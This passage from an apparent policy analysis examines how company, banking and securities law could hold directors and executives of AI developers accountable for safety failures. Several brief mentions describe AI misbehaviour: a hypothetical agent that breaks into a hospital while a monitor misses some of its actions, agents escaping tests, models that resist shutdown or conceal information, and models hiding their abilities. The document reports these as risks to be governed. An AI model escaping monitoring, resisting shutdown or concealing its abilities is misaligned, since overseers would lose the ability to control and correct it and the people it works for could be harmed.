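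They would also say that they had trusted management to make the repair. One report followed by six months of silence might look like carelessness, but three reports that each marked the repair as overdue would be much harder to explain. The ignored-warning claims at Teligent failed because the directors had apparently not been told how serious the regulator's letters were. Directors cannot easily say that they missed the significance of a finding that gives the problem's cause, its possible consequences and a deadline. The harm must also come from the problem they ignored. If the agent had entered the hospital through a process that the monitor did cover, the March finding would help the shareholders very little.

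If the directors spend two hours on the finding before releasing the model, they might question the head of testing in private, hear from an outside evaluator, require a partial repair and record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Even if they turn out to be wrong, the claim against them would almost certainly fail, because judges do not normally second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. In the McDonald's case, the court dismissed the claims against the directors for a related reason, since they had responded to the harassment complaints, even if they could have done more.

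The minutes would help shareholders prove bad faith if they showed that the directors knew the framework prohibited the release and approved it because the maximum penalty was $1 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog lists a knowing violation of law as a separate form of bad faith. It would often be less clear whether a developer had complied with its framework, as with OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. Directors who took legal advice on that question and adopted a defensible reading would probably not be liable.

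Directors who discuss a model's dangers and release it anyway are safer from liability than directors who never discuss them, even though this may seem wrong. Punishing informed decisions would give directors a reason to avoid making any, and a record of their reasons at least lets shareholders or a court examine the decision afterwards.

### Would directors be safer not knowing?

A board that deliberately arranges to receive no safety reports comes close to proving shareholders' no-system claim. This claim is the main legal deterrent to withholding findings from directors, which a cautious lawyer might otherwise favor because directors cannot knowingly ignore a report they have never seen. In Teligent, the directors' ignorance helped them defeat the ignored-warning claims, but it also supported the claim that they had no reporting system.

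A thin reporting system can protect directors from both the claim that they had no system and the claim that they ignored warnings. For example, a safety committee might receive one slide each quarter, written by the CEO's staff, that marks every risk green. Both claims would be weak because the directors have a reporting system and have seen no warning. The SolarWinds directors escaped liability with less reporting than this. Shareholders would have to show that the directors knew the slides were worthless, for example because an employee had told them so.

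The duty of officers narrows this gap somewhat. An executive who removes a finding from the slide knowing it is serious can be personally liable, as the Teligent claims against the CEO and chief scientific officer illustrate. The quarterly employee reports under SB 53 narrow the gap further. But an executive who leaves out a finding because they honestly think it is unimportant has not acted in bad faith.

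Automated reporting could widen the gap. Matera points out that AI systems increasingly determine which risks directors see. If a developer uses its own models to sort thousands of incidents and draft the board's summary, the directors could honestly say that no warning reached them. They could more easily show good faith if someone regularly checked a sample of the incidents the models left out.

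### Who can sue, and what they can see

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. Shareholders bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. The hospital in the example could sue the developer for its own losses but could not base a claim on the directors' oversight duty.

The board normally decides whether the company should sue anyone. Shareholders can bypass it only by showing in detail that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. This makes it hard for shareholders to sue a CEO who hid a finding from an innocent board, since that board can still judge fairly whether to sue. Shareholders must also have owned their shares when the misconduct happened. A safety researcher who held shares at that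 time could in principle sue the directors who ignored their finding.

Shareholders need evidence before they sue, and they rely on their right to inspect company records to get it. Courts used to order some companies to hand over emails, but in March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal documents, such as the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. If the company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce substitutes. Otherwise, a shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need and support it with clear and convincing evidence.

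A safety report that went to a board committee is therefore much easier to obtain than one that stayed with management. But the new wording may not cover the most important report, one that directors received and took no action on. The company could argue that they did not receive it "in connection with" any action. A court might reject this argument, since accepting it would reward the directors for doing nothing.

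The change makes minutes more important to both sides. After the 2021 Boeing decision, the law firm Weil Gotshal was already advising boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to shareholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). If a safety committee's minutes do not mention a test result, a judge may infer that nobody discussed it.

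Ownership also makes it harder to sue directors at private companies. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms often hold most of the votes in a startup and have seats on its board. The investors with the most at stake may therefore have to sue their own representatives.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against wider ones. If the directors approved a dangerous release, a shareholder could argue that they had put revenue ahead of the safe development of AI.

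Delaware law makes it difficult to challenge how directors of a public benefit corporation balance the interests they must consider. Directors meet the balancing requirement if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance properly does not count as bad faith when directors have no conflict, so they would usually owe no damages. A court could still order the company to change course. People outside the company, including those the public benefit is meant to help, cannot sue to enforce it.

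Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A listing would therefore let many more of Anthropic's investors sue over balancing. The threshold does not seem to apply to ordinary oversight claims.

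The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI's business is far above the threshold, so the Foundation could sue the business's directors for neglecting the mission. But most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board and would have to authorise a suit against themselves. On safety questions, the attorneys general's conditions go further than the balancing rule by requiring directors to consider only the mission.

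Because the Foundation has no shareholders, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are responsible for going to court if its directors neglect its charitable purpose. Unlike shareholders, they do not need to own a stake, and they can demand documents that the inspection right no longer covers. But they have many other duties and answer to voters, so their interest in a technical failure may depend on how much public attention it receives.

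California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI could also help shareholders indirectly. If OpenAI has to pay penalties, shareholders can claim them as the company's loss. If the evidence shows when directors learned that agents were escaping from tests, shareholders may also have the dates they need for an oversight claim. They would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

### Companies outside Delaware

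In 2025 OpenAI's business, its nonprofit parent, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia were all Delaware corporations. Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada, and its owner, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation. Shareholders who blamed SpaceX's directors for ignoring a safety finding about xAI's models would therefore rely mainly on Texas law.

Texas gave directors more protection in 2025. At companies covered by the new rules, a shareholder must show that directors committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, or acted beyond the company's powers. These companies may also set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 per cent for bringing a derivative suit, which would exclude nearly every shareholder at a company of SpaceX's size. Nevada similarly limits directors' liability to intentional misconduct, fraud and knowing violations of law. A board that never set up a reporting system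 would probably face less risk of liability in Texas or Nevada than in Delaware, though a board that knowingly broke a safety law could be liable in all three states.

Delaware has to consider this competition when it decides how strict to be, because companies can leave. The lawyer Frank Favia said in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that a ruling for Blue Bell's directors could give Delaware an edge over Texas and Nevada, while one that made directors' jobs harder could have the opposite effect.

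## Personal accountability of directors and executives in banking, and its use for AI

UK bank regulators can fine an executive for carelessness without proving bad faith or waiting for a shareholder to sue. They do this under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes a named person responsible for each important part of a bank. US bank agencies can fine or remove individuals, and US securities law makes chief executives sign their companies' financial reports. None of these rules makes anyone at a frontier AI developer personally responsible for the safety of its models.

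### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Parliament created the regime after the financial crisis, when regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because committees shared responsibility for most decisions. It took effect in March 2016. The PRA runs it for banks together with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

A bank generally may not appoint a senior manager until the regulators approve them. Senior managers include the CEO, the chief risk officer and the directors who chair the board and its main committees, but not most other non-executive directors. The bank first checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. The regulators then have three months to decide, though the PRA decided 98 per cent of applications within two months in the latest quarterly figures from the FCA (2026).

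Each candidate also needs a statement of responsibilities setting out what they will answer for. The bank keeps a map of how these statements fit together, so a regulator can see whether anyone is responsible for, say, computer systems. Some responsibilities must always be assigned to someone. At a large bank, for example, one non-executive director must protect the independence of the whistleblowing channel.

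Once in the post, the manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank follows the rules. To hold the manager liable for a breach, the regulator must prove that the manager was responsible for the activity involved and did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The original 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed that clause in 2016. Regulators can also accuse a manager of breaking a conduct rule, which likewise requires reasonable steps.

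### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The PRA used that conduct rule against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its computer systems to a new platform. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the disruption affected all 550 branches.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the sister company that built the platform. On 5 April, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS relied partly on assurances from its own suppliers, who had attached caveats.

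Abarca reduced this to one paragraph in a memo that recommended going ahead. He wrote that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied TSB could rely on its letter. Neither the memo nor any of the board's papers included the letter, so directors could not see how much of it was expectation rather than fact.

The PRA faulted Abarca for not checking whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances, and for not making sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller launches. It reduced his fine from £116,600 to £81,620 because he settled. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, highlights the direct finding that he should not have assured the board in the way he did.

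The PRA did not need to show that Abarca had lied or knowingly neglected his job. A court applying Delaware's oversight duty would probably have treated the same facts as carelessness and rejected a claim for damages. At an AI developer, a rule comparable to the PRA's could apply to an executive who relied on a supplier's letter or an unfinished test when telling directors that a safeguard worked.

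### How often regulators punish senior managers

The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to figures cited by the law firm Macfarlanes, which expected more fines within one to two years. However, many investigations end without a penalty, and the FCA has published few fines on senior managers even though the regime covers thousands of firms.

In one of the first cases, in May 2018, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then the CEO of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. Under a similar rule, AI safety staff could turn to a regulator if an executive tried to identify the author of an anonymous report.

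A low number of fines could mean that the regime makes managers careful or that regulators seldom catch careless ones. To find out which, researchers would need to compare similar banks with and without the regime, which is difficult because it covers every bank in the country.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The UK government and the two regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individuals accountable. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. They simplify matters such as criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

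Larger changes need an act of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to let banks fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Managers appointed this way would have the same duties as those the regulators approve in advance. The government would also move the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute into the regulators' rules. By May, it had included the necessary changes in a wider financial services measure, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The FCA expected to consult on its part of the reforms later in the year.

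The most criticised part of the regime requires banks to certify every year that staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs if they could do significant harm. Large firms told HM Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality. The government intends to remove the annual requirement from the statute. A minority of the 58 respondents argued that the requirement supports a culture of accountability among more junior staff. An AI law could assign named responsibilities to a few executives without requiring annual certificates for other staff.

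### US agencies' powers over individuals

A US banking regulator can remove a director or officer and ban them from banking if it proves misconduct, a harmful effect and a culpable state of mind. The misconduct might be breaking a law or following an unsafe practice, and the effect could be a loss to the bank or a gain to the person. The state of mind must be dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A director who left a known, serious finding open year after year might meet the state-of-mind condition, but one who overlooked such a finding once would not.

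The agencies can also impose civil penalties for each day a violation continues. Congress set the daily maximums at $5,000, $25,000 and $1 million, depending mainly on whether the person acted recklessly or knowingly and how much harm followed. The agencies raise these maximums for inflation. A bank generally may not pay these penalties for its directors or insure them against the cost. By contrast, insurers covered the Boeing directors' entire settlement.

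In the best-known case, the OCC pursued John Stumpf, the former CEO of Wells Fargo, after employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. He accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking in January 2020. Such cases may become rarer because the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the definition of an unsafe practice, which is one of the grounds for removal, in November 2026.

### The FDIC's lawsuit over Silicon Valley Bank

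When a bank fails, the FDIC takes over the bank's legal claims and can sue the people who ran it. In January 2025 it sued 17 former officers and directors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), including the CEO, Gregory Becker, and the chief financial officer, Daniel Beck. It alleges that they ignored the bank's own risk policies and basic standards of prudent banking.

An opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a related case lists the FDIC's main complaints about how SVB was run. The FDIC says the bank bought billions of dollars of long-term debt at low interest rates, sold hedges (contracts that protect against changes in interest rates) and paid a $294 million dividend to its parent company. The FDIC makes similar complaints against the individual officers and directors.

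Becker told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the Federal Reserve had signalled that interest rates would stay low, and that nobody could have prepared for such a fast run. Directors can also point out that examiners issued no formal finding on SVB's interest-rate risk until November 2022. They can rely on the business judgment rule too, which protects informed decisions made in good faith.

Judge Noël Wise nevertheless let the lawsuit proceed on 23 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). She did not decide whether the allegations are true, and there seems to have been no final judgment by December 2026.

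The related case, between the FDIC and the trust that succeeded SVB's parent, is further along. In February 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that California law holds officers to an ordinary standard of care, while the business judgment rule protects directors, as Bloomberg's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reports. After a 12-day trial, she found that former executives had negligently taken excessive interest-rate and liquidity risks with the board's encouragement. PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC* reports that she held the trust responsible for the loss. Her ruling does not decide whether the 17 people must pay, but Wise will hear much of the same evidence.

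No public agency would take over an AI developer's legal claims in this way. If a model caused a disaster and the company survived, its own board would normally decide whether to sue the executives.

### What a chief executive certifies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the CEO and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign every annual and quarterly report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false or misleading statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they have set up controls to ensure important information reaches them and have tested whether those controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and about any fraud involving the managers who run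 them.

An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the executive does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

The act does not require anyone below the two executives to sign. But a CEO with forty subsidiaries cannot personally check all their figures, so many companies ask the head of each subsidiary to certify its own. Those heads ask their managers for similar assurances. A manager who refuses to sign alerts the CEO to a problem before the report comes out, though managers who sign the same form every quarter may stop reading it.

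Evidence that certification makes executives more honest is limited. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first CEO charged under the certification rules, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Early studies of how investors responded had mixed results and don't show whether reports became more accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no sign that the first certifications in 2002 affected share prices, while Beverly Hirtle found that shares in certifying banking groups rose.

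A certificate also covers only its stated subject, and an executive can accurately report a dangerous investment without making it safer. SVB's certified accounts for 2022, published two weeks before it failed, disclosed large unrealised losses on its securities.

| Rule | Who brings the case | What they must show about the person |
|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | PRA or FCA | Did not take reasonable steps in their own area |
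| US removal order | Bank agency | Misconduct, a harmful effect, and dishonesty or disregard for safety |
| US civil penalty | Bank agency | A breach of a law or order; larger penalties usually require recklessness or knowledge |
| FDIC lawsuit after a failure | FDIC | Negligence; how serious it must be depends on state law and the person's role |
| Criminal penalty for a false certificate | Federal prosecutors | Knew that the report did not meet the law's requirements |

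### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so Amodei and his chief financial officer will have to certify its annual and quarterly reports.

Like other listed companies, Anthropic will have to explain each year how its board oversees risk. Under a 2023 federal rule, it must also name any board committee that oversees cybersecurity risks and describe how the committee learns about them. A company must report a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors. These cybersecurity rules concern risks to the company's own systems, so they might not cover an AI agent that broke into someone else's systems. Regulators could extend the rules to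 dangerous models with little redrafting, and outsiders would then know which directors receive safety findings and how.

Unlike the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq does not require an internal audit department. According to The Standard, Anthropic's lead independent director is Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

Executives can also face lawsuits from investors for materially false statements, which gives them a reason to disclose unpleasant facts. According to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could resist shutdown or conceal information. Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger considerably. Investors mostly need to know about risks to their money, so a listing does not guarantee a full account of risks to everyone else.

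A listing may also make it harder to delay a release. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months for computing and other commitments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, though the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Public shareholders could do little to remove that authority, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders hold most of the votes on other matters.

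OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year over AI safety concerns. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Later that month Altman said that some decisions, including on safety, are easier for a private company (askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*, 2026).

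In December, Brockman told staff that revenue would be OpenAI's most important business measure and that they should prepare for more scrutiny. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) reports that he also promised to keep prioritising safeguards and to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission. If OpenAI's executives had to certify safety reports as well as accounts, they would have a personal reason to keep that promise when revenue fell short.

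### Naming the people responsible for AI safety

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to name senior staff responsible for following their safety protocols. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. An earlier draft made false statements perjury, but legislators removed that provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, doesn't require developers to name responsible staff or have an executive sign a statement of compliance.

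A rule based on the UK regime could give each person a separate responsibility. The table shows how this could work in the earlier invented example, in which a monitor missed 18 per cent of an agent's actions.

| Named person | Responsibility | Reasonable steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | Releasing models and using them internally | Suspend the agent, or record why it may keep running |
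| Head of agent infrastructure | Monitoring internal agents | Retest the monitor when the agent gains new tools |
| Head of safety testing | Complete and prompt findings | Send directors the full finding within five working days |
| Chair of the board's safety committee | Following up findings | Refuse to close the finding until someone has tested the repair |

With such a list, no executive could later claim to have assumed a colleague was handling the monitor. The list would also help at OpenAI, where outsiders disagreed in 2026 about whether a preparedness team still existed, and at xAI, where Musk has said that everyone is responsible for safety. An executive who might have to defend a summary personally has good reason to attach the underlying test report. The rule could also apply to SpaceX, whatever Texas company law allows, if a state or federal law made it a condition of selling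 models.

The danger is that a company names someone to take the blame. Abarca's fine was about one six-hundredth of the £48.65 million that the two regulators imposed on TSB, and he appears to be the only person they fined, although the board oversaw the move. A head of safety who can't stop a launch would be in a worse position than Abarca, who had real control over the project. The law should therefore assign responsibility to whoever makes the launch decision. At OpenAI that is the CEO, and at Anthropic it is the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer together.

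Personal liability can also make reports less useful. A manager who fears a fine may demand many sign-offs for a routine change, or ask a tester not to put a doubt in writing. Regulators could reduce the second problem by treating a prompt, candid report as evidence that the manager took reasonable steps. They should then count an unrecorded test against the manager.

Some qualified people would refuse to serve on a board under these conditions. Independent experts are already scarce, and a university professor might not risk their savings for a part-time post. UK banks still fill their senior posts, but approval figures do not include people who decided not to apply. The UK approach deters fewer candidates by holding mainly executives and committee chairs responsible. A developer could protect its other directors in the same way.

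### Signed safety reports and safety-linked pay

A CEO could certify that a report includes every serious finding they know of, lists the tests that staff planned but did not run, and attaches any written dissent. The certificate would cover only the report, because no CEO can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. Before signing, a CEO would probably ask the head of testing to certify the results, and a refusal would go on record. The board's safety committee should receive the CEO's certificate before a release, because directors can do less with it afterwards.

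A possible template is New York's requirement that banks and insurers file a yearly statement on cybersecurity with its Department of Financial Services, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security. They must either certify that the company materially complied with the department's rules or acknowledge that it did not and say how it will correct the problem, so executives can report a failure instead of signing a false certification. The same department will oversee the RAISE Act, although the act does not appear to require such a statement for AI safety.

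Companies can tie pay to safety without a law requiring it. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity, after hackers broke into its systems. But if executives earned more when staff reported fewer incidents, they would have a reason to discourage reports. A board could instead cut bonuses when repairs are overdue, or hold back part of each bonus for several years and cancel it if an executive concealed a finding.

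The threat of losing a bonus may not deter founders and early executives, because they own shares whose value could rise by far more than the bonus after a successful launch. Requiring them to keep their shares for several years would help, because a later disaster could then cost them money, but they would still gain from a dangerous launch that happened to go well.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as reasonable. The PRA compared Abarca with a reasonable chief information officer, a role that exists at thousands of companies. Only a handful of people have run safety testing at a frontier AI developer, and they disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. If a regulator fined one of them for choosing the wrong method, it might be punishing a reasonable scientific judgement. But many failures involve no such dispute. A regulator can ask why nobody retested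 a monitor, or why an executive told directors that unfinished tests had gone well, even if researchers disagree about how to measure deception.
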